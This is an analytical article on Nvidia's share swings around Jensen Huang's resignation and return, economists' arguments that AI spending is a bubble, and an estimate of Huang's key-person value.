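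Culper Research also stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell. As a short seller, it borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The firm disclosed its position and warned readers that it was likely to trade in the shares right after publishing. It could therefore profit if the report frightened investors, even if its estimate was too high. Nvidia's shares closed at a new high on the day of the report. By mid-November they had fallen 27.9% from their May peak, according to *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (Hong, 2026). The fall does not confirm the 20% figure, because investors had many other reasons to sell by then.

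Culper Research argued that Beijing was now blocking imports of Nvidia's chips and that this would leave a "massive air gap" in the company's revenue for the current year. So far, revenue has doubled instead. Either China's share of revenue was smaller than Culper thought or other buyers took the chips.

Nvidia's answer on whether its chips were diverted to China has changed. In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that the company had checked data centers around the world and "found no diversion". He testified behind closed doors in the House on December 1, 2026. Afterward Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had been diverted to China (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). In his prepared remarks, Huang maintained that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips there. Lawmakers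 also criticized him over a New York Times report that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after putting it on an internal block list. These accounts do not establish how large the Chinese share was.

The dispute alone cannot explain the low forward ratio. If Nvidia lost a fifth of its expected profit and found no other buyers, analysts would expect earnings of about $12 per share, and the ratio on November 20 would still have been only 10.5. Nvidia would probably find some other buyers, since it told investors that supply was limiting its growth more than demand was. Estrada considered new export rules the greater danger. A bill before the Senate would require the Commerce Department to certify that buyers of advanced chips do not support adversaries' militaries, and these checks could slow sales to customers with no connection to China.

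### Trust and leadership

Investors who explained the fall at the time talked less about the latest profits than about whom to believe. Jenny Harrington, who thought Huang had destroyed his own credibility, expected a slower recovery than the stock's supporters did. Her argument applies to more than customer financing, because investors cannot check for themselves where Nvidia's chips end up or how firm its orders are, and must trust the people who report this. According to Tangermann, Wired reported that directors had been frustrated by Huang's "lack of candor" before he resigned. Wired relied on unnamed sources, and the board later said it was satisfied with his candor.

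Jim Lebenthal, who owns the stock and appeared on the same CNBC program as Harrington, thought the price already reflected "a worst case". The shares then lost another 20% in four sessions. He may still have been right about what the company was worth, but more bad news could push the price lower.

Other explanations concerned who would run the company. Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". If so, a new chief executive might not have been able to rely on them, and the growth forecasts would have been less secure than they looked. But Musk did not list these deals, and Nvidia had reported $390 billion of supply commitments.

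Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research told MarketWatch that fund managers who had held Nvidia as a "safety stock" were now "rotating out". Good results would not bring them back quickly, because they had bought the shares for stability, which Nvidia no longer offered without a permanent chief executive.

David Miller of Catalyst Funds thought the shares' weakness after strong earnings showed "how much it will take to restore confidence". His worries included the company's leadership and the investigations. The board settled the leadership question the following Monday, and the shares jumped. But the investigations continued, and the shares lost most of that gain within two weeks.

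## Jared Bernstein's case that AI is probably a bubble

Jared Bernstein, a policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, thinks companies plan to spend far more on AI than it will plausibly earn them. On November 12, the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, he called AI "probably a bubble" in a conversation with the economists Paul Krugman and Jason Furman, which Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*. Bernstein had been making this case since October 2025 with Ryan Cummings, the institute's chief of staff. Their argument is about the whole industry's spending and does not depend on who runs Nvidia.

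### Definitions of a bubble

*Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the usual definition of a bubble, a period when asset prices greatly exceed what long-term fundamentals justify. For a share, the fundamentals are mainly the company's future profits, discounted for delay and risk. By this definition, AI shares are in a bubble if no reasonable forecast of profits supports their prices.

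Bernstein and Cummings compare investment with profit instead. In a post on Bernstein's newsletter, econjared, they wrote that a bubble occurs when people keep investing far more in something than its plausible profits could justify. For AI, this would mean that companies keep spending more on chips and data centers than AI could ever earn back. Such a bubble doesn't require high share prices. Nvidia's low price-earnings ratio is weak evidence against one, since Nvidia receives the money and its customers would bear most of the losses.

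Some economists define a bubble more strictly, as a price rise whose reversal investors could have predicted at the time. A crash in AI shares would not be enough to meet this definition, because prices also fall on bad news that nobody could have foreseen. Bernstein and Cummings do not claim that AI shares meet it. They called a bubble "more likely than not" and wrote that nobody can be sure of one until it pops.

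Bernstein and Cummings thought the best academic explanation of the AI boom came from the economists Pástor and Veronesi, who showed in 2009 that investing heavily in a fast-spreading technology can be rational even when its value is uncertain, because investors who wait to learn how profitable it will be may miss the gains. If profits disappoint, prices fall and some of the investment is wasted, even though nobody made a foolish decision. Such a boom would look like a bubble under a definition that compares investment with profit, but not under one based on whether prices were reasonable given what investors knew.

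AI could be useful even if it is a bubble. Bernstein and Cummings point to railroads in the 1870s and the internet in the late 1990s, which both transformed the economy and went through bubbles. *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (Thompson, 2026) reports that telecom companies built so much fiber that more than 95% of it lay unused in the early 2000s. People still went on to use the internet for almost everything. AI shares could also be too expensive even if every data center were full, because competition might force AI companies to pass most of the benefits on to their customers. Bernstein thinks AI is probably a bubble, but he still expects it to raise productivity significantly, with an effect that is "perhaps even transformational."

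### The argument in October 2025

Bernstein and Cummings set out their case in *The A.I. Bubble Looks Real*, published in The New York Times in October 2025. Their newsletter post the same day gave more of the figures. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were planning $335 billion of capital spending that year, on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Only a small part of these companies' earnings came from AI. If AI made businesses only slightly more productive in the short run, it would not generate enough profit to justify the spending.

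The columnist Nir Kaissar had objected that today's large technology companies are much more profitable than those of the dot-com era. The "Magnificent Seven" (these four plus Apple, Nvidia and Tesla) earned a 68% return on shareholders' equity in the previous year, more than double the figure for the eight largest companies at the height of the dot-com bubble. Bernstein and Cummings accepted this but replied that, apart from Nvidia's, nearly all the growth in those earnings came from businesses other than AI, such as advertising, ordinary cloud services and online shopping. Amazon expected AI to bring in tens of billions of dollars over several years, while its total revenue was hundreds of billions a year.

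One of their examples was wrong. They wrote that AI contributed only 13 percentage points to annual growth of 157% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft had reported growth of 31% for Azure and 157% for the AI services within it, so AI provided about two-fifths of Azure's growth. The mistake made AI revenue look less important than it was, but it does not overturn their argument, because Azure was only one part of Microsoft.

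This first version was weak because it compared spending with current AI earnings, while investors care about future earnings. Nearly every new technology costs more than it earns at the start. The argument needed an estimate of how much AI would have to earn, and Bernstein said that he and Cummings roughly quantified the gap only in later work.

### The figures in November 2026

Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026) summarizes the numbers Bernstein gave Krugman and Furman. The table compares them with the numbers from 13 months earlier.

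| | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $335 billion planned by four companies for 2025 | More than $1 trillion by the industry since 2024, about $6 trillion planned through 2030 |
| Revenue from AI | A small part of large companies' earnings | Just under $300 billion |
| Revenue needed | No figure in the newsletter post | $2 trillion to $3 trillion |

AI revenue would have to grow roughly seven- to tenfold to close this gap. If the $300 billion is annual revenue for 2026 and the deadline is 2030, that means 61% growth a year to reach $2 trillion, or 78% for $3 trillion. Such growth is possible for a young industry, and Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October. But Nvidia's sales rise when companies spend more on AI, whereas the revenue Bernstein describes has to come from people and businesses who pay to use it.

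Other estimates of planned spending are as large or larger. Bernstein said a Brookings paper strengthened his suspicions. This was probably Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), which counted data center projects across the United States. It put the cost of an AI campus at about $41 billion per gigawatt of power capacity and total investment from 2025 to 2032 at $10.3 trillion, or 3.6% of US economic output each year. A later version lowered the total to nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). Either total averages more than $1 trillion a year, a similar pace to Bernstein's $6 trillion by 2030.

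Two other estimates also support his figure for the revenue needed. The consulting firm Bain put it at about $2 trillion of new annual revenue by 2030, according to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated that this year's roughly $750 billion of spending by hyperscalers must bring in $1.5 trillion from end customers over the life of the equipment, or $2 for every $1 spent. At that ratio, $6 trillion of spending would need $12 trillion of revenue. Spread over five or six years, this would be $2 trillion to $2.4 trillion a year, which is in the lower part of Bernstein's range.

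### What would have to be true for $6 trillion to pay off

Raw Story's summary does not explain how Bernstein got from $6 trillion of spending to $2 trillion or $3 trillion of revenue. A simple calculation gives a similar answer and shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose investors want a yearly return *r*, and an asset lasts *L* years. For each dollar it cost, the asset must then bring in a yearly payment of

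*a* = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*L*))

Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. The revenue needed each year is

*R* = (*a*₁*K*₁ + *a*₂*K*₂) / *m*

Here *K*₁ is the cost of chips and other computing equipment, *K*₂ is the cost of buildings and power supply, and *m* is the fraction of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of campus costs, or $4 trillion out of $6 trillion. The other inputs are round numbers: equipment lasts five years, buildings last 20, investors want a 10% return, and *m* is 60%.

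The yearly payments are then 26.4 cents per dollar of equipment and 11.7 cents per dollar of buildings, for a total of $1.29 trillion. Dividing that total by 0.6 gives revenue of about $2.2 trillion a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | $2.2 trillion |
| Equipment lasts 3 years | $3.1 trillion |
| Equipment lasts 8 years | $1.6 trillion |
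| Investors accept a 5% return | $1.8 trillion |
| Only 40% of revenue is left after running costs | $3.2 trillion |
| Companies build half as much | $1.1 trillion |

Bernstein's range is reasonable on these assumptions, but it depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. Thompson quotes Furman as writing that the price of renting an Nvidia H100, which came out in 2022, had risen more than 50% since the previous December. Rents would not be rising if four-year-old chips were nearly worthless. If that lasts, the revenue needed is closer to $1.6 trillion than $3 trillion, which is still more than five times what the industry takes in now.

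By the same arithmetic, the gap is smaller for money already spent. At 36 cents of yearly revenue per dollar invested, $1 trillion of spending requires about $360 billion a year, not much more than the revenue Bernstein cited. He said the amount already spent was above $1 trillion, and $1.5 trillion would require $540 billion a year. In either case, most of his gap comes from data centers that companies plan but have not yet built.

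Companies can cancel plans, so AI users and investors may never have to support $6 trillion of data centers. Stephen Roach, an economist who also believes AI is in a bubble, expects this outcome. *More to the Story than Nvidia* (Roach, 2026) compares the planned spending in the Brookings paper, 3.6% of output, with an average of 1.1% during five earlier building booms, from canals to telecoms, and concludes that the spending "won't happen". Canceled plans would be bad for Nvidia even if they saved its customers from wasting money, because analysts' profit forecasts assume that the customers keep buying.

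### Spending, revenue and share prices so far

Capital spending has grown even faster than Bernstein and Cummings described. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. Not all of this is for AI, but Nvidia alone sold $107.6 billion of data center products in the quarter to October 25. At that rate, its customers would spend about $430 billion a year on those products, more than the nearly $300 billion Bernstein gave for all AI revenue.

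The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because chips bought this year should earn money for several years. But Raw Story does not define the $300 billion, which may count some money twice, and that would make the comparison more alarming. When a customer pays Anthropic to use its Claude models and Anthropic pays a cloud company for the computing, both companies record revenue, but only the customer's payment brings new money into the industry. Anthropic's annualized revenue is rumored to be around $60 billion, interest.co.nz reported, so $300 billion looks high for AI developers alone and probably includes a good deal of cloud computing revenue.

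Customers are bidding up chip rental prices, which is the best current evidence against overbuilding. Telecom companies, by contrast, could not fill their fiber, so Thompson concluded that AI is "the opposite story". But many of the bidders are AI developers who pay partly with investors' money. If that funding stopped, the developers would have to rent fewer chips, and prices could fall quickly even if AI remained just as useful. Thompson also saw signs that revenue growth at the leading developers was slowing.

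Share prices do not show an obvious bubble either. In a post that Thompson quotes, Furman calculated that the S&P 500 had risen about 135% since the end of 2019 and its companies' earnings about 125%. Investors were therefore paying only about 4% more for each dollar of earnings than before the boom.

But AI spending itself inflates those earnings. Nvidia records its profit when it delivers a chip, while the buyer spreads the cost over the chip's working life. Suppose Nvidia sells $100 billion of chips that cost $25 billion to make, and the buyers write them off over five years. In the first year, Nvidia's profit rises by $75 billion and the buyers' profits fall by $20 billion, so their combined earnings are $55 billion higher even if the chips earn nothing. Over the full five years, those chips would produce a combined loss of $25 billion. As long as spending keeps growing, companies record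 the profits before most of the costs, so a price-earnings ratio can look normal during a bubble.

Baker thinks the whole market is overvalued. A widely used ratio developed by the economist Robert Shiller compares share prices with average earnings over the previous ten years. It stood at about 40, close to its peak in 2000. Furman objects that this looks backward, since profits have risen sharply in recent years. Baker answers with current figures, which put the value of US shares at close to $80 trillion and companies' after-tax profits at a little under $3.4 trillion, a ratio of about 24. Profits would have to rise 18% to bring that ratio down to 20 without a fall in prices. Furman's comparison with 2019 shows that the ratio has not risen much, but Baker argues that it was already high.

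### The newer worry about borrowing

Bernstein told Krugman that he had become more worried about borrowing since the first article. Companies such as Meta and Amazon had at first paid for AI mostly with cash from their other businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh found that in 2026 the five large spenders' combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, borrowed a net total of more than $75 billion through bonds and other debt in the first nine months of 2026, according to Roach, up from a little more than $11 billion in the same months of 2025. Oracle is more exposed. Fortune (2026) reported that it had negative cash flow of $23.7 billion in its last fiscal year, nearly $130 billion of debt, and $260 billion of lease commitments for AI projects that had yet to begin. Its bet on AI depends largely on its contract with OpenAI.

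Borrowing changes who loses money if an investment fails, though it doesn't make failure more likely. If Meta wastes its own cash, its shareholders lose money and the company carries on. A borrower whose data centers earn too little may default, and its lenders may then refuse credit to other builders whose projects are sound. Bernstein also worries that much of the borrowing is opaque. Van Nieuwerburgh describes leases, joint ventures and special-purpose companies that separate the businesses using the computers from those that own them and owe the debt. These arrangements make it hard for outsiders to tell how much a company would have to pay if a project failed.

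In 2025 Bernstein and Cummings were somewhat reassured by the high interest rates on this debt. CoreWeave was paying 9% when the US government could borrow for ten years at around 4%, so lenders knew that CoreWeave might not repay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, lenders and investors had treated risky mortgages as safe. High interest compensates lenders for the defaults they expect, but it protects them less if many borrowers default at once, and it makes each borrower's debt harder to repay. By November 12, 2026, the ten-year government rate had risen to 5.1%.

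### Furman's doubts

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said he takes different sides on different days about whether AI is a bubble. His best argument that it is one is that little ties customers to one AI provider, whereas Google won about 90% of the search market and Facebook attracted users because their friends were already there. Furman said that if someone complains to Claude about high bills, it will suggest trying ChatGPT and provide a file to help them switch. He also thinks older models are good enough for most purposes. He compared newer ones to a car whose top speed rises from 200 miles an hour to 1,000, which racing drivers would want but other people wouldn't need.

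This strengthens the least certain part of Bernstein's case, which is how much profit AI can plausibly make. Developers may make little profit even when demand is very high if customers can switch easily and are content with last year's model. Low profits would affect developers such as OpenAI more than Nvidia, although a developer with thin profits will eventually have to buy fewer chips.

Furman nevertheless does not trust himself to call a bubble, because he has been wrong before. In April 2017, Tesla's market capitalization passed those of Ford and General Motors, though it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year and they made millions. Furman thought this was a massive bubble. Tesla's shares have since risen about 2,000%, so they would have to fall about 95% to return to their price at the time. His mistake is a good reason for humility about share prices, but a weaker reason to doubt that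 companies are overbuilding. He misjudged what investors would pay for Tesla, and their paying more did not depend on finding enough demand for trillions of dollars' worth of new factories.

He also mentioned "small probabilities of infinity," the idea that Anthropic does not need a high chance of taking over most of the economy to justify its valuation. For example, a hypothetical AI company might be worth $50 billion in the ordinary case and $20 trillion if it comes to dominate the world economy. With a 5% chance of the second outcome, its expected value is just over $1 trillion. With a 1% chance it is about $250 billion, and nobody can tell from current sales data which probability is right.

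This argument has two limits. Several companies cannot all take over the same economy, so the probabilities that investors assign to each one doing so should total no more than 100%. The argument also applies to shares but not to loans. A shareholder in the imaginary company would gain enormously from the best outcome, but a lender would only get the loan back with interest. A small chance of enormous profits can therefore justify a high valuation for Anthropic, but it does little to justify the debts of a company that builds data centers for it.

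Furman said he holds nearly all his financial assets in a global stock fund, and he accepted that this amounts to betting there is no bubble. Bernstein said he had partly sold out of the sector and owned no SpaceX shares. Neither choice is strong evidence about whether there is a bubble, but Bernstein's partial sale is consistent with his view that AI is probably one.

### Krugman and the missing mania

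Krugman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2008, said he was surprisingly uncertain whether AI is a bubble. The size of the spending and the memory of the dot-com years push him toward calling it one. The internet turned out to be very important, but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain. On the other side, he said that the technology analyst Azeem Azhar understands AI better than he does and has reasons for thinking the spending makes sense.

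Krugman also sees no public obsession with AI investing like those of earlier manias. In the late 1990s, bars showed the financial channel CNBC instead of sports, and during the housing boom there were television shows about buying and reselling houses. Established companies are doing most of the AI spending now, and Krugman half-jokingly suggested that billionaires who had been in technology for decades were trying to repeat their former glory, in a "tech-bro midlife crisis".

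The absence of a popular mania counts against one explanation of bubbles, in which irrational traders push prices so far that betting against them becomes too dangerous. Bernstein and Cummings had already doubted that small investors trade enough to explain AI prices. Other explanations don't require a mania. In a model that the economist Abhijit Banerjee published in 1992, people with good information of their own still follow the crowd because they believe others know more. Index funds can add to this herding automatically because they hold more of any company whose market capitalization has risen.

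In October 2025, more than half of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey said AI stocks were in a bubble, according to Connecticut Public's *Is the AI boom an AI bubble?* (2025). Investors who suspect a bubble can still hold the shares because selling too early is costly. This behavior is closer to Banerjee's herding, or to Pástor and Veronesi's rational gamble, than to a mania.

### What Bernstein said about Nvidia

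The three economists spoke on the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, but Krugman opened by saying he hoped they could mostly avoid "honeypots", a reference to the spying allegations. When Krugman asked whether AI was a bubble, Bernstein cited the gap between spending and plausible earnings and the growth in borrowing, but not Huang's exit.

Circular financing is the part of his argument most relevant to Nvidia. Raw Story reports his concern that it, along with opaque borrowing, could make a bust worse once prices fell. Raw Story does not report any view from him on whether Huang's departure would cause such a fall, or on Nvidia's guarantees in particular.

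Others made the connection to Huang more directly. Baker discussed the conversation four days later in a newsletter about Nvidia's troubles, but the prediction that Nvidia's customers would get less support was Baker's own. Bomey wrote on November 25 that doubts about AI spending had not gone away "just because Jensen Huang is back on the job". That was the reporter's own judgment, and the article did not quote Bernstein. Chris Brigati, chief investment officer of the investment firm SWBC, told clients much the same thing as Bomey.

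That day the rating agency S&P Global warned that it might lower Nvidia's AA credit rating, citing the board's independence and the company's reliance on one person. The warning is relevant to Bernstein's concern about borrowing because lenders accept Nvidia's guarantees on the strength of its credit. A one-step cut would still leave Nvidia a very strong borrower, but it would show how a problem in one company's boardroom could raise borrowing costs for data centers elsewhere.

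### What a burst would do to the economy

If companies stopped building data centers, the direct loss to the United States would be smaller than the total spending suggests. Furman estimates that about 75% of data center investment is spent on imports, mainly chips and other equipment. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces, so each $100 cut from this investment would reduce US output by about $25. Krugman noted that Taiwan and South Korea would bear most of the remaining loss. Baker understood Furman to expect lower investment to reduce GDP by 0.3%, and thought this too low. If 75% of the investment is spent on imports, GDP would fall by that much if companies cut somewhat less than $400 billion a year, about half of what the five large companies are spending.

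The three agreed that falling share prices would do more damage in the United States. People spend less when their investments lose value, which economists call the wealth effect. Bernstein and Cummings used an estimate that spending falls by 2.8 cents for each dollar lost. In October 2025 the Magnificent Seven were worth $20.4 trillion, so a fall of one-third would have cut consumer spending by about $190 billion a year, or over half a percent of GDP. A fall of half would have cut it by $286 billion.

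Their estimate leaves out every other company. Baker took Furman's central case to be a loss of $10 trillion across the stock market. If spending falls by 3 cents for each dollar lost, that reduces it by $300 billion, or about 1% of GDP. Baker expects worse, because shares in companies with little connection to technology also fell in the bust of 2000 to 2002, with General Motors losing more than 60% and McDonald's almost 70%. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, examined falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 and projected substantial drops in consumption. Using Baker's figure of $80 trillion for all US shares and 3 cents on the dollar, a 25% fall in the whole market would cut spending by $600 billion, about 2% of GDP, and a 50% fall by twice as much.

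November's sell-off briefly came close to Furman's case. By November 20 the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its record, and a similar fall across all US shares would erase about $9 trillion. Households probably did not cut their spending much in response, because losses have to last before people feel poorer, and the market recovered about half of that week's loss the following Monday.

Consumer spending has also depended more on the stock market lately. EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026) reported an estimate that about half of the 2% growth in consumer spending in 2025 came from share wealth. Bernstein and Cummings cited figures from the economist Mark Zandi that are consistent with this. They show spending flat for most consumers and booming among the richest, who own most of the shares. Bernstein and Cummings warned that Zandi's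 breakdown by income group relies on imputed data.

Furman pointed out that stock market busts alone rarely cause recessions. He estimated that the AI boom added 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to economic growth, and Bernstein said Zandi's estimate was also 0.7. Losing all of that would slow the economy but might not shrink it, especially since output had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. In 2025, Bernstein and Cummings thought a burst could cause a recession, but probably a much milder one than the recession after the housing bubble. Bernstein has since become worried about debt, which makes a mild outcome less certain because defaults could spread the losses to lenders and to borrowers outside AI.

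The government might do little to help if the bubble burst. Krugman had earlier argued in *Warning: The Fed Can't Rescue AI* that the Federal Reserve could not save the industry and might not be able to prevent a wider recession. On November 12 he predicted that if a bust came within two years, the White House and Congress would fail to agree on new spending or tax cuts. Furman was less sure, since President Trump had acted aggressively during the COVID pandemic and might like to sign stimulus checks. Bernstein noted that the budget deficit was already above 6% of GDP.

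Furman's deepest fear was that companies, which usually rehire after a recession, might find this time that AI could do the work of the people they had laid off. "That terrifies me," he said. In that case, AI could permanently replace workers even though it had earned too little to prevent heavy losses for the investors who paid for the data centers.

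## What it shows that one executive's job moved the price so much

Bernstein's argument about AI spending doesn't depend on who runs Nvidia, yet the company's market capitalization rose by about $950 billion on the day Huang got his job back. Dean Baker, the economist who thinks Nvidia inflated its sales by subsidizing customers, has argued that anyone who considers Huang essential to the AI boom must also believe the boom is a bubble. Whether the price movements support Baker depends on what Huang contributed to the company and how much of the movements reflected his value to it.

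### Estimating Huang's key-person value

Key-person value is the part of a company's market value that depends on one individual staying in the job. Investors normally cannot observe it, because they cannot see the share price with and without the person at the same time. A surprise announcement changes the person's position within minutes, while the company's products, customers and cash stay the same. If the announcement contains no other news, the change in price shows what investors think the person is worth to the company.

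The rise on November 23 understates this value, because investors had already allowed for some chance that Huang would return. The price before the news was an average of two values, weighted by that chance:

*P*₀ = *p* × *V*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *V*₀

Here *P*₀ is the price before the news, *p* is the chance of his return, *V*₁ is the value of a share with Huang and *V*₀ its value without him. Once the board had reinstated him, the price was simply *V*₁. Rearranging gives his value per share:

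*V*₁ − *V*₀ = (*V*₁ − *P*₀) / (1 − *p*)

Nvidia closed at $125.53 on November 20 and at $165.05 on November 23. If investors on November 20 saw a 20% chance that Huang would return, they valued a share at about $116 without him and $165 with him, a difference of about $49. The next table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Assumed chance of return | Value of a share without Huang | Difference per share | Difference for the whole company |
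|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $125.53 | $39.52 | $0.95 trillion |
| 11% | $120.65 | $44.40 | $1.07 trillion |
| 20% | $115.65 | $49.40 | $1.19 trillion |
| 40% | $99.18 | $65.87 | $1.59 trillion |
| 60% | $66.25 | $98.80 | $2.38 trillion |

Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, treated the whole rise in Nvidia's market value as Huang's value to the company, which is correct only if investors had thought he had no chance of returning.

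Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give some idea of the real odds. On Sunday evening, the odds of Huang returning were roughly 11% on Polymarket. They were 19% there early on Monday, and about 16% in a smaller contract on Kalshi just before the news (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%*). The Sunday figure is the closest to Friday's closing price. These are rough numbers. Kalshi's three options added up to 106%, and traders had bet less than $100,000 on them.

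The contracts also covered only who would be Nvidia's next chief executive. Some investors may have expected Huang to come back later, after somebody else had held the job. On November 16 Polymarket traders put the chance of his return at 12% by the end of the year and 40% by December 2027, according to *Nvidia stock teeters again* (Pringle, 2026). The next day the board ruled out his return, which presumably lowered both. A chance between 10% and 20% is therefore reasonable, and within that range the estimate changes by only about $5 a share.

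At 20%, Huang's value would be $1.19 trillion, or 30% of Nvidia's market capitalization. The shares closed on November 23 at 11 times expected earnings, so that value corresponds to about $108 billion a year in profit that Nvidia would earn only with Huang. That is a lot to attribute to one person at a company that already has products, customers and several years of designs in progress.

His exit allows a second estimate. The shares fell $23.79 between November 6, the last close before he admitted the affair, and November 13. If investors had been nearly certain that he would stay and afterward saw an 11% chance of his return, his value was about $27 a share, little more than half the $50 estimated from his return. But the S&P 500 rose that week and jumped on the day he came back. Subtracting twice the index's movement in both cases, as in the earlier event study, gives about $37 from his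 exit and $35 from his return. The agreement is partly luck, because investors were also reacting to other news about Nvidia both times. Still, it suggests that $50 is too high, unless Huang was moving the whole market.

### Other news in the same announcement

The calculation assumes that only Huang's position changed on November 23, but the board also ended the search for a successor that it had hired Heidrick & Struggles to run. Pringle noted reports that Nvidia had approached Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, but investors did not know who would get the job or when. They were comparing Huang with months of uncertainty followed by an unknown person. If the board had announced a strong successor that morning instead, the shares might also have risen, though probably by less.

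Investors also saw evidence that the president would step in when Nvidia's shares fell. *Nvidia's comeback bet* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that his intervention was "very important" and that the falling market had "probably" influenced his thinking. This evidence was valuable whoever ran the company, because Nvidia depends on federal decisions about export licenses. It also complicates the arithmetic, because if a lower share price made a rescue more likely, *p* was rising as the price fell.

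The announcement also eased legal fears. Trump and the directors both vouched for Huang, so investors had less reason to worry that the board knew something damaging. The relief was incomplete because Senator Elizabeth Warren, who will head the Senate Banking Committee next year, called the decision "reckless" and said the committee would look into Nvidia's compliance with export controls.

Some of the buyers may have been short sellers closing their bets against the stock. After a sudden jump, many short sellers may buy back shares at once to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further even if Nvidia's likely earnings have not changed. Closing prices do not show how much of the day's buying came from short sellers.

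All of these make the estimate of Huang's value too high, but another error makes it too low. The formula treats $165.05 as the value of a share with Huang secure in the job, though Condon pointed out that his second term might not survive the congressional investigations, the lawsuits and the board's own inquiry. If investors saw only an 80% chance that he would stay, the announcement raised his chances by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%, instead of by 80. The same price rise would then imply that Huang was worth about $66 a share.

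Revell (2026), in *What Jensen Huang's return means for Nvidia*, cited analysts who said the reinstatement had removed an "overhang", an unresolved worry that holds a price down. This describes the day's price move better than a dollar value for Huang would, because it covers the search, the politics and the legal questions together.

### How a company comes to depend on one person

Part of Huang's value may have come from the way he ran Nvidia. About 60 people reported directly to him, and he boasted that Nvidia had no contract with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. Musk saw such handshake deals as a reason to bring him back. But Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a leadership expert at the Yale School of Management, told Condon that there was "no reason" for the missing contracts and that having so many direct reports meant nobody else had the full picture.

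If Sonnenfeld is right, a large key-person value partly reflects bad organization. Suppose a share is worth $165 with Huang and $120 without him, and that written contracts and a trained deputy would raise the value without him to $150. His key-person value would fall from $45 to $15, yet shareholders would lose nothing while he stayed and would lose $30 less per share if he left. A board can therefore face pressure to keep an executive because it failed to prepare for replacing him.

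Some analysts thought preparation would not have helped. "Jensen is Nvidia, right?" said Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein. *If You Bought Nvidia Stock One Year Ago* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the firm halved its price target, its forecast of where the shares would trade, from $400 to $200 on the day Huang resigned. Taken literally, that cut implies that his departure destroyed more value than Nvidia's entire market capitalization at the time. But the new target was about 20% above that day's close, so the firm did not consider the shares too expensive even without him.

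### What happened at other companies

Companies whose chief executives left over personal conduct underperformed the S&P 500's average return in the following year, according to a comparison by the financial services firm StoneX, which CBS News reported on November 16 in *Nvidia could struggle to regain investor trust, other CEO scandals suggest* (2026). Hewlett-Packard's shares fell nearly 29% in the 12 months after Mark Hurd left.

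The sample is too small to support much of a forecast. Of its 12 companies, seven lagged the index and five beat it, according to EconoTimes. If each stock had an independent, even chance of lagging, at least seven would lag 39% of the time. StockTitan separately analyzed six departures during board reviews and found that four of the stocks lagged, which is no more conclusive. The two samples may also overlap.

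The immediate reactions were mostly mild. McDonald's shares fell 2.7% in the first session after the company fired Steve Easterbrook in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, and Intel's fell about 2.4% when Brian Krzanich resigned in 2018 over a past relationship with an employee. Hewlett-Packard's fell 8%. *Amazon, Microsoft rose after founder scandals* (Varghese, 2026) reports that a year later, McDonald's was up about 14% from its close that first day and Intel was down about 9%. Nvidia's 4.3% fall on November 12 was within the range of these first-day falls, but its 14% fall on November 20, the day of the accounting news, was well above it.

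A larger study, *CEO Turnovers* (Farah and Li, 2021), covers chief executives forced out for any reason. It examined 187 such departures between 2003 and 2012 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. It separated executives whose companies' shares had beaten the market over the previous three years from those whose companies' shares had lagged. In the five days around the announcement, the average abnormal return was −3.4% for the 53 successful executives and +1.0% for the 125 unsuccessful ones. Investors evidently cared whether the executive being removed had done well.

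Investors also cared about explanations. When a company gave no clear reason for a forced departure, the average abnormal return over the five days was −3.2%, compared with +1.5% when it gave one. Nvidia's directors gave no reason until November 17.

Three years after the successful executives left, the median company had trailed the market by 13 points. This result is less certain than the five-day one because it is based on only 51 companies and is barely distinguishable from chance.

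Tiarsmith (2026), in *Jensen Huang Just Resigned From Nvidia*, placed Huang clearly among the successful executives. Nvidia's shares had risen 258% in three years, against 79% for the S&P 500. Like about half the companies in Farah and Li's study, Nvidia had no permanent successor ready. Over the comparable five days, its shares fell about 12%, or about 9% after subtracting twice the S&P 500's movement. That is more than two and a half times the average for successful executives. But the study included no company as large as Nvidia and did not treat founders separately.

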